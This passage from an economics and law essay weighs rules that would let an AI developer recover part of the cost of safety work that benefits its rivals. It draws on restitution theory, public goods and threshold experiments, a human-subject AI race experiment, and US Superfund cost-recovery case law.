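| Rules | What the doctor pays | What the builder recovers | Condition |
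|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and B1 | The harm, 100 | The neighbours' benefit, 10 | None |
| H2 and B2 | The cost she avoided, 20 | The neighbours' share of the cost, 7.5 | None |
| H3 and B3 | The harm, 100 | The neighbours' benefit, 10 | The doctor was careless; the builder's spending was reasonable |
| H4 and B4 | The cost she avoided, 20 | The neighbours' share of the cost, 7.5 | The doctor was careless; the builder's spending was reasonable |

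Courts usually apply H1 or H3 to accidents. When they let a rescuer on land recover anything, they generally apply B4, which covers reasonable costs.

Paying the builder the whole benefit gives her the best incentives, because she gains whatever the neighbours gain. But the neighbours then have no reason to make the garden more useful to themselves, for instance by building windows that face it. Similarly, a developer would have no reason to adapt a shared safety test to its own models if all the gain went to the test's author. If the neighbours pay only the builder's reasonable costs, they keep any extra value they create, but she has too little reason to look for good sites. Likewise, a company that repairs flaws would recover the cost of each repair but not the cost of the months it spent searching. Cooter and Porat suggest a payment between cost and benefit for professionals whose preparation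 matters.

They would also divide the cost by the chance of success when the payer recovers only after succeeding, as in Landes and Posner's market. US courts do not adjust awards to rescuers in this way. Wonnell (1998) points out that a doctor who treats an unconscious patient can collect a fee even if the treatment fails. He explains this as enforcing the contract the patient would have made, which would normally pay for the attempt.

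### The obligor's incentive to wait

Unlike the neighbours, who had no duty to build a garden, an obligor has to act whether or not anyone else does. In the earlier example, closing the hole in B's connector would cost B $1.2 million or A $2 million. Without reimbursement, B saves $1.2 million if A acts first, so it may wait unless it expects a penalty or damages that outweigh the saving.

Even if a rule makes B repay the $1.2 million it saved, B still has reason to wait. It is no worse off for waiting, keeps its money for longer, and can leave its engineers on other work. It may also never have to repay. If A has a 50% chance of recovering the money, B can expect to repay $600,000 and keep the other $600,000.

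If B had to repay A's full $2 million and A always collected, delay would cost B an extra $800,000, so B would do the work itself. But if A had a 50% chance of collecting, B's expected bill would be $1 million, again less than the cost of acting. At those odds, the award would have to exceed $2.4 million for waiting to cost B more than acting.

Cooter and Porat are more optimistic about repaying reasonable costs. In their example, a car owner who must pay for a rescue has the right incentive to look after the car. But he would lose the car if nobody came, whereas patients and hospitals would suffer much of the harm from B's delay. So an obligor like B probably needs to face more than repayment, such as a fine for missing the deadline. Cooter and Porat object to charging the car owner the full value of the car because he would then take too many precautions against needing a rescue. This objection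 is weaker for B, which already has a duty to act on time.

Wonnell compares reimbursement with a rule that forces capable bystanders to help for free. Both weaken a person's reason to avoid trouble, but reimbursement weakens it much less because the rescued person has to pay. Requiring leading developers to repair everyone's software for free would therefore give careless developers more reason to wait for help than reimbursement would.

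Reimbursement can also tempt the rescuer to wait. Cooter and Porat warn that a rescuer might put someone in danger to profit from the rescue. If A could claim payment only in an emergency, A might find B's flaw in March and say nothing until an attack began in June. Requiring A to notify B as soon as A discovers the flaw would reduce that risk and give B a chance to do the cheaper repair.

### Valuing the benefit and collecting the money

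If a court overestimates how much the other firms benefit, reimbursement can leave the firms worse off than no reimbursement. Suppose the middle and small firms each valued the pool at only 5 ln G. The efficient level of spending would be $70 million, but a 40% recovery would still raise spending to $100 million, and the three firms together would be $4.2 million worse off than without reimbursement. If the middle and small firms each valued the pool at 59 ln G instead, spending under the 40% rule would be well below the efficient level, but the rule would still help.

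Porat replies that courts should lean towards undervaluing the benefit, because only the payer chose to act and so it should bear the risk of error. Low awards also give the payer a reason to seek an agreement first. He adds that benefits to companies are easier to value than a family's enjoyment of a park, which nobody can observe, because a company mainly cares about money. If insurers lowered premiums for every company that used a patched program, the reduction would be good evidence of the benefit. This reply works well for patches, but hardly at all for research that might make a catastrophe less likely. Few benefits of that research would count as indisputable, so much of the work that companies neglect would not be reimbursed.

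Porat also discusses a paper by Oren Bar-Gill and Lucian Bebchuk, which considers a market where sellers could deliver goods without consent and then recover their value. Because courts would misjudge quality, poor sellers would enter the market and buyers who valued the goods least would leave. Judges would then raise their estimates to fit the remaining buyers, driving out more buyers, and the market might collapse. Porat replies that this argument applies to markets where consent is practical. The reply is weaker for AI developers who can negotiate with one another, so the case for reimbursement among them depends heavily on treating a refusal to pay as a barrier to agreement.

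Collecting the money is costly too. The 40% rule is worth $11.1 million to the three firms, so they end up worse off if they spend more than that on lawyers and experts. If the large firm wins only half the time, the limit falls to $7.3 million. Recipients also know more than the payer about what they gained, and Porat notes that they have good reason to hide or understate it. AI companies that keep their safety methods private could easily do so.

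The burden could be heavier still, according to an argument Porat draws from the economist Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci. If everyone obeys a rule against carelessness, nobody has to sue, but a duty to pay for benefits requires a new claim for every benefit. Porat replies that in practice people often dispute liability and damages, so nobody can tell in advance which system would produce more lawsuits. He accepts that the duty to pay makes no sense when many people each gain a little, and would confine it to small groups with large benefits that a court can verify. AI developers fit the requirement of a small group better than the requirement that a court can verify the benefits.

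### Excessive work and work that suits the payer

A payer that recovers all its costs has no reason to stop spending. If the large firm recovered 90% of its costs, it would spend $600 million, six times the efficient amount. Cooter and Porat say that unconditional repayment of a rescuer's costs has no advantages. Much of the problem goes away if the payer recovers only reasonable costs and bears the share that corresponds to its own benefit, as the builder does when she pays half the price of her garden.

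A payer can manipulate the adjustment for failed attempts by understating the chance of success. If a repair costs $2 million and has an 80% chance of working, the adjusted award is $2.5 million. If the payer convinces the court that the chance was only 40%, the award rises to $5 million.

Reimbursing only costs can also lead a developer to choose the less valuable project. Suppose a developer has $10 million for one project. A filter tuned to its own chatbot would be worth $11 million to the developer and $4 million to its rivals, while a general test would be worth $6 million to the developer and $14 million to its rivals. If the rivals repay a share of the cost equal to their share of the total benefit, the developer gains $3.7 million from the filter and $3 million from the test, so it builds the filter even though the test is worth $5 million more in total.

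Porat acknowledges this drawback of limiting recovery to costs but thinks the protection against overvaluation is worth it. His conditions help in this example, though. The developer would have built the filter without reimbursement, because the filter is worth more to the developer than it costs. If the filter therefore earns no payment, the developer gains only $1 million from it and chooses the test. Among rivals, a court would also have to ask whether a project harmed the companies billed for it. A developer might design a test around its own model that makes competitors look unsafe, and the condition about offsetting effects should exclude a claim for reimbursement of that test.

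### Work done in one's own interest

Friedmann objects to paying people who acted for their own benefit. An entrepreneur who builds an amusement park has already decided that the expected profit justifies the cost, even if the park also raises the price of nearby land. He doesn't need another reward, and the neighbours should be free to spend their money on other things. Friedmann regards this freedom not to buy as the other half of freedom of contract.

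He seems clearly right about the first $60 million in the three-firm example, because the large firm spends that much for its own reasons. Porat similarly would not make neighbours contribute to a shopping mall that the owner expects to be profitable anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to the next $40 million, which the large firm won't spend unless the others contribute. He and Porat disagree mainly about projects that would not otherwise go ahead.

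Friedmann makes exceptions when someone has to act to save existing property. For example, a riverside landowner may have to choose between letting the land flood and building a dike that also protects a neighbour who refuses to pay. If the dike costs more than either property is worth, it might never be built. In his view, the case for reimbursement is strongest when the payer acted under great pressure, the parties' interests were close and the benefit was beyond dispute. He would have let the quarry owner recover part of the pumping costs, though the neighbour could have waited to pay until it worked or sold its own quarry. Under this approach, a developer might be reimbursed for urgently repairing software that it and its rivals all depended on, but not for creating a new benchmark.

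In the dike example, Friedmann would excuse the neighbour from paying if no flood would have come, because the neighbour had correctly bet on that. This test would be hard for AI safety work to meet. Records of attempted attacks can sometimes show that a patch prevented damage, but a company that pays to make a rare disaster less likely will usually see no disaster, and so cannot show whether its work prevented one. Reimbursing a share of the reasonable cost regardless of the outcome would avoid this problem, but only if a court could judge beforehand that the risk was worth reducing. When a large group benefits, Friedmann thinks private claims become too complicated and a public authority should build the dike and pay for it through taxes.

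## Laboratory experiments on contributions and refunds

Experimenters can study the projects over which Porat and Friedmann disagree by giving people money and letting them contribute to a shared pool.

In a common version of the public goods game, each of four players gets 20 tokens, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash. Each player privately decides how many tokens to put into a pool, and every token in the pool pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including anyone who put in nothing. A player who contributes g tokens to a pool of G ends the round with

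20 − g + 0.4G

If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything ends with 44, and the others end with 24 each. A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, whatever the others do, so a player who cares only about money contributes nothing.

Real players usually start by contributing 40% to 60% of their tokens, then contribute less as the game goes on. In Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), students played ten rounds. Average contributions were 38% of the tokens in groups that stayed together and 19% in groups that changed each round. In the changing groups, contributions fell close to zero by the end.

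One explanation for the decline is that many people will contribute only if others do. When Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked participants how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, about half said they would give more if the others gave more, and roughly a third would give nothing whatever the others gave. The first group cuts back after seeing others give less. Contributions to a joint fund among AI developers could decline in the same way, so generous pledges in its first year would be weak evidence of what members would give in its fifth.

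### Punishment, talk and matching

Fehr and Gächter also let players see what each member of their group had contributed and pay to reduce that member's earnings. Average contributions rose to 85% of players' endowments in groups that stayed together and 58% in groups that changed. Players in the changing groups paid to punish people even though they couldn't recognise them in later rounds. Because punishment costs both sides money, higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings. A developer could punish a free-riding rival by criticising it publicly or by withholding future results from it, where that is possible.

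*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined earlier experiments and found that letting people communicate also raised cooperation, by about one standard deviation. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average participant who could communicate would cooperate more than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Rival companies can meet too, but competition law may limit what they can agree on.

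Matching means a donor adds money to each contribution. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 past supporters of an American charity. Offering a match raised revenue per letter by 19%, but offering $3 for each dollar did no better than offering $1. A foundation that wants developers to contribute may therefore gain little by making its match very generous, although a developer's finance department would probably consider the ratio more carefully than the charity's supporters did.

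Reuben and Riedl (2009), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, studied groups in which one member gained enough from the pool to contribute for selfish reasons, like the large firm in the three-firm example. Punishment raised contributions less in these groups than in ordinary ones. Players directed less punishment at the worst free-riders, who also responded less when punished. One large beneficiary guarantees some funding but seems to make it harder to get the others to pay.

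A large early gift can increase later giving when a project has a funding target. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, varied the letters that a university sent to 3,000 households. Announcing that the campaign already had 67% of its goal, instead of 10%, raised nearly six times as much. Simple crowding out would predict the opposite, with households giving less because the early donor had given more. The announcement may have convinced them that the campaign would succeed.

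### Returning money when a project falls short

Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market*, studied groups that get no benefit until their contributions reach a threshold. They tested different thresholds and a money-back guarantee, which returns contributions if the group misses the threshold. Contributions above the threshold continued to benefit the group.

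Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, ran a similar game in which any surplus was lost. In each session, ten students received 10 tokens each per round. If their total contributions reached a threshold, such as 50 tokens, every student got a reward. The largest reward was 40 tokens, and most sessions had 25 rounds.

The guarantee made the biggest difference where the reward was small. When each player would receive 7.5 tokens if the group reached its threshold of 50, a group without the guarantee averaged 39 tokens in the first five rounds and 0.3 in the last five, and never reached the threshold. A group with the guarantee averaged 45.5 and 49.2 tokens over the same periods and reached the threshold in 7 of 25 rounds.

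| Threshold | Reward per player | Successful rounds without the guarantee | Successful rounds with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.5 | 0, 0 | 7 |
| 50 | 11 | 2, 1, 6 | 5 |
| 50 | 20 | 9, 1 | 11 |
| 50 | 30 | 1, 11 | 15 |
| 75 | 10 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 75 | 22.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 75 | 32.5 | 4 | 9 |

(Each number is the result of one session of 25 rounds.)

Across these sessions, groups succeeded in 31% of rounds with the guarantee and 12% without it. Sessions with identical rules could have very different results, such as 1 success in one and 11 in another, so comparing two single sessions means little. The overall pattern is more convincing, and Cadsby and Maynes conclude that the guarantee encourages contributions, especially when the threshold is high.

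Even with the guarantee, most rounds failed. At a threshold of 75 and a reward of 10, two groups with the guarantee contributed an average of 72 and 67 tokens but reached the threshold only 2 and 3 times. A group without it contributed an average of 15. Each player is still tempted to give slightly less and hope that someone else makes up the difference. Players also lose only the reward if the group narrowly misses the threshold, since everyone gets their tokens back.

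Cadsby and Maynes also found that groups did better when players could contribute any amount than when they had to give all or nothing. Ten players can reach a threshold of 50 tokens by giving 5 each, but under the all-or-nothing rule exactly five of them have to give 10, and the players aren't told which five. This is an argument against charging a single membership fee for a joint safety fund, at least among companies that can't negotiate who pays.

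A refund matters less when partial funding is still useful. In *No Refund, No Problem*, Jacobson and Spraggon (2025) used a game in which every contribution brought some benefit and reaching a threshold brought more. Almost all groups reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. Refunds that contributors could choose to take after the project failed worked relatively poorly. Half of a planned set of safety tests would still catch some failures, so a refund guarantee is probably less important for a fund that pays for such tests than for one that pays for a single expensive tool.

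Outside the laboratory, the refund offer in the university campaign raised contributions by about 20%, far less than the seed money did. Tabarrok's proposal goes further than a refund by paying a bonus to people who pledge to a project that fails. *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Good Provision* (2021) tested such a bonus in the laboratory and found that it made groups more likely to fund the project.

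### Returning money when a project collects too much

A fund with a target can also overshoot it. *Alternative Rebate Rules in the Provision of a Threshold Public Good* (Marks and Croson, 1998) compared three rules for handling the surplus. Each of five players had 55 tokens, worth a cent each, and received 50 cents if the group contributed at least 125 tokens. All three versions had the money-back guarantee. Four groups played 25 rounds under each rule.

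If all five players contribute 30 tokens, the group has 25 more than it needs. Under the no-rebate rule, the extra tokens are lost. A proportional rebate returns 5 tokens to each player. The third rule spends the surplus on more of the same kind of good, which pays every player 0.4 cents per extra token, or 10 cents each.

| Rule for the surplus | Average group contribution | Rounds that reached 125 | Rounds that hit exactly 125 | Players who gave an equal share of 25 |
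|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 124.5 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Returned in proportion | 124.9 | 59% | 7% | 28% |
| Spent on more of the good | 138.2 | 69% | 3% | 7% |

Marks and Croson found that spending the surplus raised significantly more money but did not significantly change how often groups reached the target. Contributions varied much more from round to round under this rule, so groups often gave far too much and then too little. With only four groups per rule, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between success rates of 59% and 69%.

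Players had the strongest reason to aim exactly at the target under the rule that any surplus was lost, and half of their contributions were an equal share of the target. This rule would suit developers that wanted a predictable budget and an equal split. A developer that wanted as much safety work as possible would prefer to promise that extra money would pay for more tests. But the equal split was obvious to the players because they all had the same income and reward, and developers that value a test differently would have no such obvious division.

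### Payments from those who gave less

The refunds and rebates in these games return a contributor's own money, whereas a reimbursement rule takes money from others who benefited. In *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods*, Falkinger, Fehr and colleagues (2000) tested a rule closer to reimbursement. It rewards players who contribute more than the rest of their group and charges players who contribute less.

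Suppose a player in the four-player game receives 0.6 tokens for each token by which her contribution exceeds the average of the other three, and pays 0.6 for each token by which it falls short. If she gives 20 and the others give 10 each, she receives 6 tokens and each of the others pays 2. She gets her last token back in full, because the pool returns 0.4 and the other players pay her the remaining 0.6. At a slightly higher rate, each player profits by giving all her tokens.

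The 40% rule in the three-firm example works in the same way. When Falkinger and colleagues introduced the rule in their experiments, contributions moved quickly and substantially toward the efficient level. This result is encouraging for reimbursement, but the experimenters, unlike a court, knew what the pool was worth to every player and collected the payments automatically.

The form of a subsidy may matter as well as its size. Eckel and Grossman (2003), in *Rebate versus Matching*, compared two financially equivalent subsidies. With a 50% rebate, a donor gives $10 to a charity and gets $5 back. With a one-for-one match, the donor gives $5 and someone else adds $5. Charities received between 1.2 and 2 times as much under matching as under equivalent rebates. If companies reacted the same way, an agreement to share costs as the work proceeds would lead to more safety work than a right to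 reimbursement afterwards. A company's accountants are probably less likely than a student to treat equivalent offers differently, but they would also discount a refund that depended on winning a lawsuit.

None of the experiments described here tests liability for unrequested benefits, in which one participant does something useful without being asked and then bills the others. A researcher could test it in a game with three unequal players by letting the largest recover 40% of its spending, with or without a chance of losing the claim. The results would show whether spending rises, as theory predicts, and whether the players who owe money start waiting for someone else to act.

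### A race between safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had participants compete with each other, each playing a company racing one other company for technological supremacy. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If one chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

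The winner could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Each pair played with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each player earns 59 units if both always choose Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize but has a 10% chance of losing everything, for an expected payoff of about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8 units.

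| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants analysed | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that participants' taste for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. After seeing the early results, they added the 10% version. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often in it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for how each race had developed.

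The rival's last move better predicted a participant's next choice. When a participant had just chosen Safe and the two were about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

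The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being further ahead was associated with less Unsafe play, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers took up these questions only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the results do not show that one move causes the next.

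The participants' response to their rivals still fits the models of competing developers in which restraint is more worthwhile when rivals show it too. But the setback hurts only the player who took the risk. Players can't pay for safety work that helps a rival, or free-ride on it, so the experiment can't test whether reimbursement would change behaviour in a race.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI. They report that races made the simulated world less stable and that cooperation between countries was important for avoiding disaster. The exercise is more complex than a two-choice experiment, but its lessons come from the people who ran the sessions rather than from a comparison of different rules.

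### From small groups of students to AI companies

The sums in these experiments are tiny next to a safety budget. In the Marks and Croson game, each player earned an extra 25 cents a round if the group met its target with equal contributions. Raising the stakes may matter less than expected, since Kocher, Martinsson and Visser (2008) found in *Does Stake Size Matter for Cooperation and Punishment?* that higher stakes did not significantly change contributions or punishment. Still, no laboratory can offer stakes high enough to make a player hire lawyers or worry about bankruptcy.

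Contributions also depend on who plays. In a separate threshold experiment by Cadsby and Maynes, economics and business students drifted toward contributing nothing, while nurses as a group kept contributing close to the efficient amount. Company executives may be more like the business students. They also decide with colleagues, and *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals?*, a review by Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), found that groups usually act more as theories of self-interest predict than individuals do. Companies might therefore free-ride more than the typical participant in these games.

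Anonymity probably has the opposite effect. IPPSR's *Identifiability of Individual Contributions in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment* summarises work by Croson and Marks in which groups contributed least when players saw each person's contribution without a name attached. Groups contributed more, and about equally, when players saw either who had given what or only the group's total. A few large AI companies know one another and will meet again, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations. The result suggests that publishing each company's contribution would not necessarily raise more money than publishing the total.

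Players in the rebate experiment all knew that each would get 50 cents, whereas AI developers can hide what a shared test is worth to them. Competing developers may also lose something when a rival does well, unlike participants in the ordinary public goods game.

The difference in results between two rules in the same experiment is more likely to carry over to AI companies than the amounts people contributed. Companies can fear wasting a contribution just as students can, so a money-back guarantee might encourage them to contribute too. But a 31% success rate among Canadian students is no basis for estimating how often five AI developers would manage to fund a joint set of tests.

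## Environmental cleanup laws that reimburse or shield volunteers

No player in those experiments could do useful work unasked and then bill the others. American pollution law has allowed something like this since 1980. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund, allows a private party that cleans up contaminated land to sue those responsible for the contamination. Volunteers who clean up abandoned mines usually have nobody to sue, but since 2024 a few of them have been able to get protection from liability instead.

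### What a private party can recover

The U.S. cleanup law CERCLA makes four groups liable for a contaminated site: its present owner or operator, whoever owned or operated it when the waste was dumped, anyone who arranged for the disposal, and any hauler who chose the site. They are liable even if they were careful. Under section 107(a), they must reimburse the government's cleanup costs and also "any other necessary costs of response incurred by any other person".

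A claimant under this section can recover its costs even if nobody asked it to act, there was no emergency and it had no duty to clean up, so the volunteer rule that defeats many common-law claims doesn't apply. But the work must respond to an actual or threatened release of a hazardous substance, the costs must be necessary, and the cleanup must be consistent with the national contingency plan, a set of federal regulations on how to respond to contamination.

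Under those regulations, a private cleanup is consistent if, taken as a whole, it substantially complies with the plan and reaches the quality that CERCLA requires. The party should investigate the site, compare possible remedies and let the public comment before it picks one. Small departures don't matter, but a company that digs up and removes the soil without any of these steps may recover nothing, even if the cleanup does a lot of good. The government has an easier task because it recovers costs that are "not inconsistent" with the plan, which means the defendant has to prove a departure, whereas a private party has to prove its own compliance.

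The word "necessary" also limits recovery. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that Key Tronic, which said it had spent about $1.2 million on a cleanup on its own initiative, could not recover certain lawyers' fees. A payer that has to sue therefore bears much of the cost of suing.

Public money can sometimes pay for cleanup instead of the polluter. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, a party that obeys a federal cleanup order may ask the trust fund to reimburse it, but it generally has to show that it was not liable or that the order was arbitrary. Under the U.S. Code, the fund can also pay a private party's costs if they are approved under the national plan and a federal official certifies them.

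Congress added a separate right of contribution in 1986, in section 113(f). Judges divide the cost using whatever fairness factors they think appropriate, often including how much waste each party left, how toxic it was and whether the party cooperated with officials. For twenty years courts disagreed about how this right fitted with section 107, and therefore about whether a company that had polluted part of a site could clean it up early and still recover part of the cost.

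### Cooper Industries v. Aviall

Cooper Industries ran four aircraft engine maintenance sites in Texas until 1981, when it sold them to Aviall Services. Years later Aviall discovered that both companies had let petroleum and other hazardous substances leak into the ground. Aviall told the state, which directed the company to clean up the sites and threatened enforcement, but neither the state nor the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took formal action. Aviall started work in 1984, spent about $5 million, and sued Cooper in 1997.

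In *Cooper Industries, Inc. v. Aviall Services, Inc.* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two against Aviall. Section 113(f)(1) allows a claim for contribution "during or following" a civil action under CERCLA, and nobody had brought such an action against Aviall. Aviall could have sought contribution if it had ignored the state's warnings until the government sued it. The majority thought the wording was clear enough that it did not need to consider the law's purpose.

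The Court also declined to decide whether Aviall could use section 107 instead, because the lower courts had not considered the question. Twenty years after it started the cleanup, Aviall still didn't know whether Cooper owed it anything. Justice Ginsburg dissented and would have settled the question in Aviall's favour. She pointed out that no justice in Key Tronic had doubted that section 107 allowed one responsible party to sue another.

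To see how such a rule affects the payoff from acting early, suppose an owner can clean up a site today for $5 million. If it waits until the government sues, the pollution will spread and cleanup will cost $8 million. A court that divided the cost would make the previous owner pay 60%.

| If the owner acts before anyone sues, it has | Cost to the owner of acting now | Cost to the owner of waiting for a lawsuit |
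|---|---|---|
| No claim against the previous owner | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| A claim with a 50% chance of success | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| A claim that is sure to succeed | 2.0 | 3.2 |

(In $ million, before legal costs. The last column assumes that an owner the government has sued always obtains contribution.)

If the owner has no claim to recover costs, it saves $1.8 million by waiting, although waiting adds $3 million to the total bill. Even a 50% chance of recovery isn't quite enough to make it act sooner.

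The figures in the last column also apply only if the government sues. If the owner thinks there is only an even chance of that, waiting costs it $1.6 million on average, less than the $2 million it would pay by acting now with a claim that was sure to succeed. In this example, even with such a claim, early cleanup is cheaper only if the chance of a lawsuit exceeds 62.5%. A right to repayment therefore works best on parties that already expect to be forced to act, such as Aviall, which a state agency was threatening.

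For the next two and a half years, whether a company could recover the cost of a voluntary cleanup depended on where the site was. Yeboah, in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, cites a 2005 decision in which the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit let a utility recover the cost of cleaning up after the former operator of a gas plant. The Third Circuit refused to let companies that were partly responsible for their sites recover their costs, because their cleanups had been voluntary.

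### United States v. Atlantic Research

Atlantic Research refitted rocket motors for the United States government. According to Mondaq's *Atlantic Research Corp*, it blasted pieces of propellant out of the motors with high-pressure water and burned the pieces, and the wastewater contaminated soil and groundwater at the site in Arkansas. The company cleaned up the site voluntarily and asked the government to pay part of the cost.

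The government replied that "any other person" in section 107 did not include anyone responsible for the contamination. It was arguing partly as a polluter, since this reading would have spared it from paying in this case. The *Amicus Brief in Atlantic Research Corp* (2007), which outside parties filed in support of the company, predicted that the government's reading would lead to fewer cleanups and unfairly burden parties that volunteered.

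In *United States v. Atlantic Research Corp.* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the government's reading. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2007) explained that the ruling answered the question Aviall's case had left open. A responsible party that had cleaned up without being sued could now sue under section 107. This moved owners in much of the country from the top row of the table towards the bottom one, but not all the way, because a payer still has to find the other party, prove that its own work followed the national plan, and pay its lawyers.

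The government also worried that a polluter could use section 107 to shift the whole cost to someone else, because liability under that section is often joint and several. The Court answered that the defendant can bring a claim for contribution, and the judge can divide the cost fairly. It did not decide which section applies to a party that spends its own money under a settlement or court order.

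### Guam v. United States

The US Navy built the Ordot Dump on Guam in the 1940s and later turned it over to the island, which used it as a landfill. After the dump leaked, EPA took action under the Clean Water Act, and Guam agreed in a 2004 settlement to deal with the site. In 2017, Guam sued the United States for a share of the cost, according to Taft's *SCOTUS Reinstates Guam's CERCLA Action*. Crunden and King (2021), in *Win for states*, put the cleanup cost at $160 million.

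The United States argued that the 2004 settlement had given Guam a contribution claim, and that Guam had lost it by failing to sue within three years. In *Guam v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that only a settlement that resolves liability under CERCLA itself creates a contribution claim. The three-year limit had therefore never started to run, and Guam could sue under section 107. The Court did not decide how much the United States owed.

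If the government had won, a party that settled quickly under some other law could have lost its right to repayment without knowing it had one. For Guam, a half share would have been $80 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies CERCLA Provisions for Recouping Cleanup Costs* (2021) therefore expected the decision to make it easier for parties to recover costs. But the National Law Review's *Only CERCLA Settlements Trigger CERCLA Contribution* (2021) warns that a settlement that doesn't expressly resolve the government's CERCLA claims may not create a right to contribution. A company that settles with a state on those terms would have to rely on section 107 and prove that its work followed the national plan.

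These rules took 41 years from the law's passage to reach this point. A company deciding in 1990 whether to clean up a site could not have known which of them would apply when it sought reimbursement. I would guess that this uncertainty discouraged early action as much as any single ruling did.

### Whether these rules sped up cleanup

The prediction that Aviall's defeat would slow voluntary cleanups came from lawyers and state governments, some of whom had a stake in the outcome. The period between December 2004 and June 2007 would make a good test, because courts in different regions ruled differently. But it was short, and property prices rose and then began to fall during it, which would also affect how many owners wanted to clean up and sell land.

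Economists have studied liability more than repayment. Hilary Sigman (2001), in *The Pace of Progress at Superfund Sites*, estimated how quickly sites moved through the three main stages of the federal programme. A site's threatened harm had little effect on its speed, whereas liable parties and local communities had considerable influence. This fits the idea that parties facing a bill care about timing, but a site with many liable companies is also likely to be larger and more complicated, which would slow it down anyway.

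Her later study, *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land* (2010), compared US cities under different state liability rules. Joint and several liability was associated with lower industrial land prices and more vacant industrial land in central cities. If lower prices had fully made up for the risk, the land would not have stayed empty, so the vacancies suggest that fear of liability kept some buyers away. However, states may choose strict rules because they have a lot of contamination, which could itself explain the lower prices and vacancies.

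Most states try to reduce this fear through voluntary cleanup programmes. An owner investigates a site, cleans it to a standard the state accepts, and receives a letter or agreement that limits what the state can demand later. In *Determinants and Effects on Property Values of Participation in Voluntary Cleanup Programs*, Anna Alberini (2007) found that Colorado properties with confirmed contamination sold for 47% less than comparable clean ones. Joining the state's programme seemed to raise the price, but the effect was not statistically significant.

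Alberini also found that most properties in the programme had never appeared on EPA's registers of contaminated sites, and that most applicants wanted the state to confirm that no further action was needed, without doing any cleanup. Large parcels and those in residential areas were more likely to join. She suspected that many owners of valuable land wanted the state to declare it clean at little cost to them. Counting the sites that enter such a programme would therefore greatly overstate how much cleanup it causes.

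Oregon's programme is more encouraging. In *What Drives Participation in State Voluntary Cleanup Programs?*, Allen Blackman and colleagues (2010) modelled how long sites took to join and found that pressure from regulators drove participation, particularly the state's practice of publishing a list of contaminated sites. Officials may have listed sites whose owners were already likely to act, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the result fits the worked example, where an owner with a perfect claim for repayment has little reason to hurry unless it expects the authorities to pursue it.

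None of these studies isolates the effect of a private payer gaining or losing the right to bill another company. The three Supreme Court cases show how that right changes incentives, but the size of the change is unmeasured.

### Abandoned mines

CERCLA's cost recovery helps a volunteer only if there is a responsible party who can pay. Many old gold, silver and lead mines have no such party. EPA's *Good Samaritan Program Update* (2026) counts more than 100,000 abandoned hardrock mine sites with hazards to health or the environment, and cites an estimate that cleaning them up would cost $50 billion or more.

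The risk of liability kept willing volunteers from cleaning up contaminated sites. Under CERCLA, someone who does work at a site can be treated as one of its operators and become liable for the whole site. Under the Clean Water Act, a group that rerouted polluted water from a mine could also become responsible for treating that water indefinitely. In *New hope for the abandoned consequences of hard-rock mining* (Mehaffey, 2026), EPA regional administrator Emma Pokon says that standards might also change later, and the government could then call on the volunteer, among other parties, to do more work.

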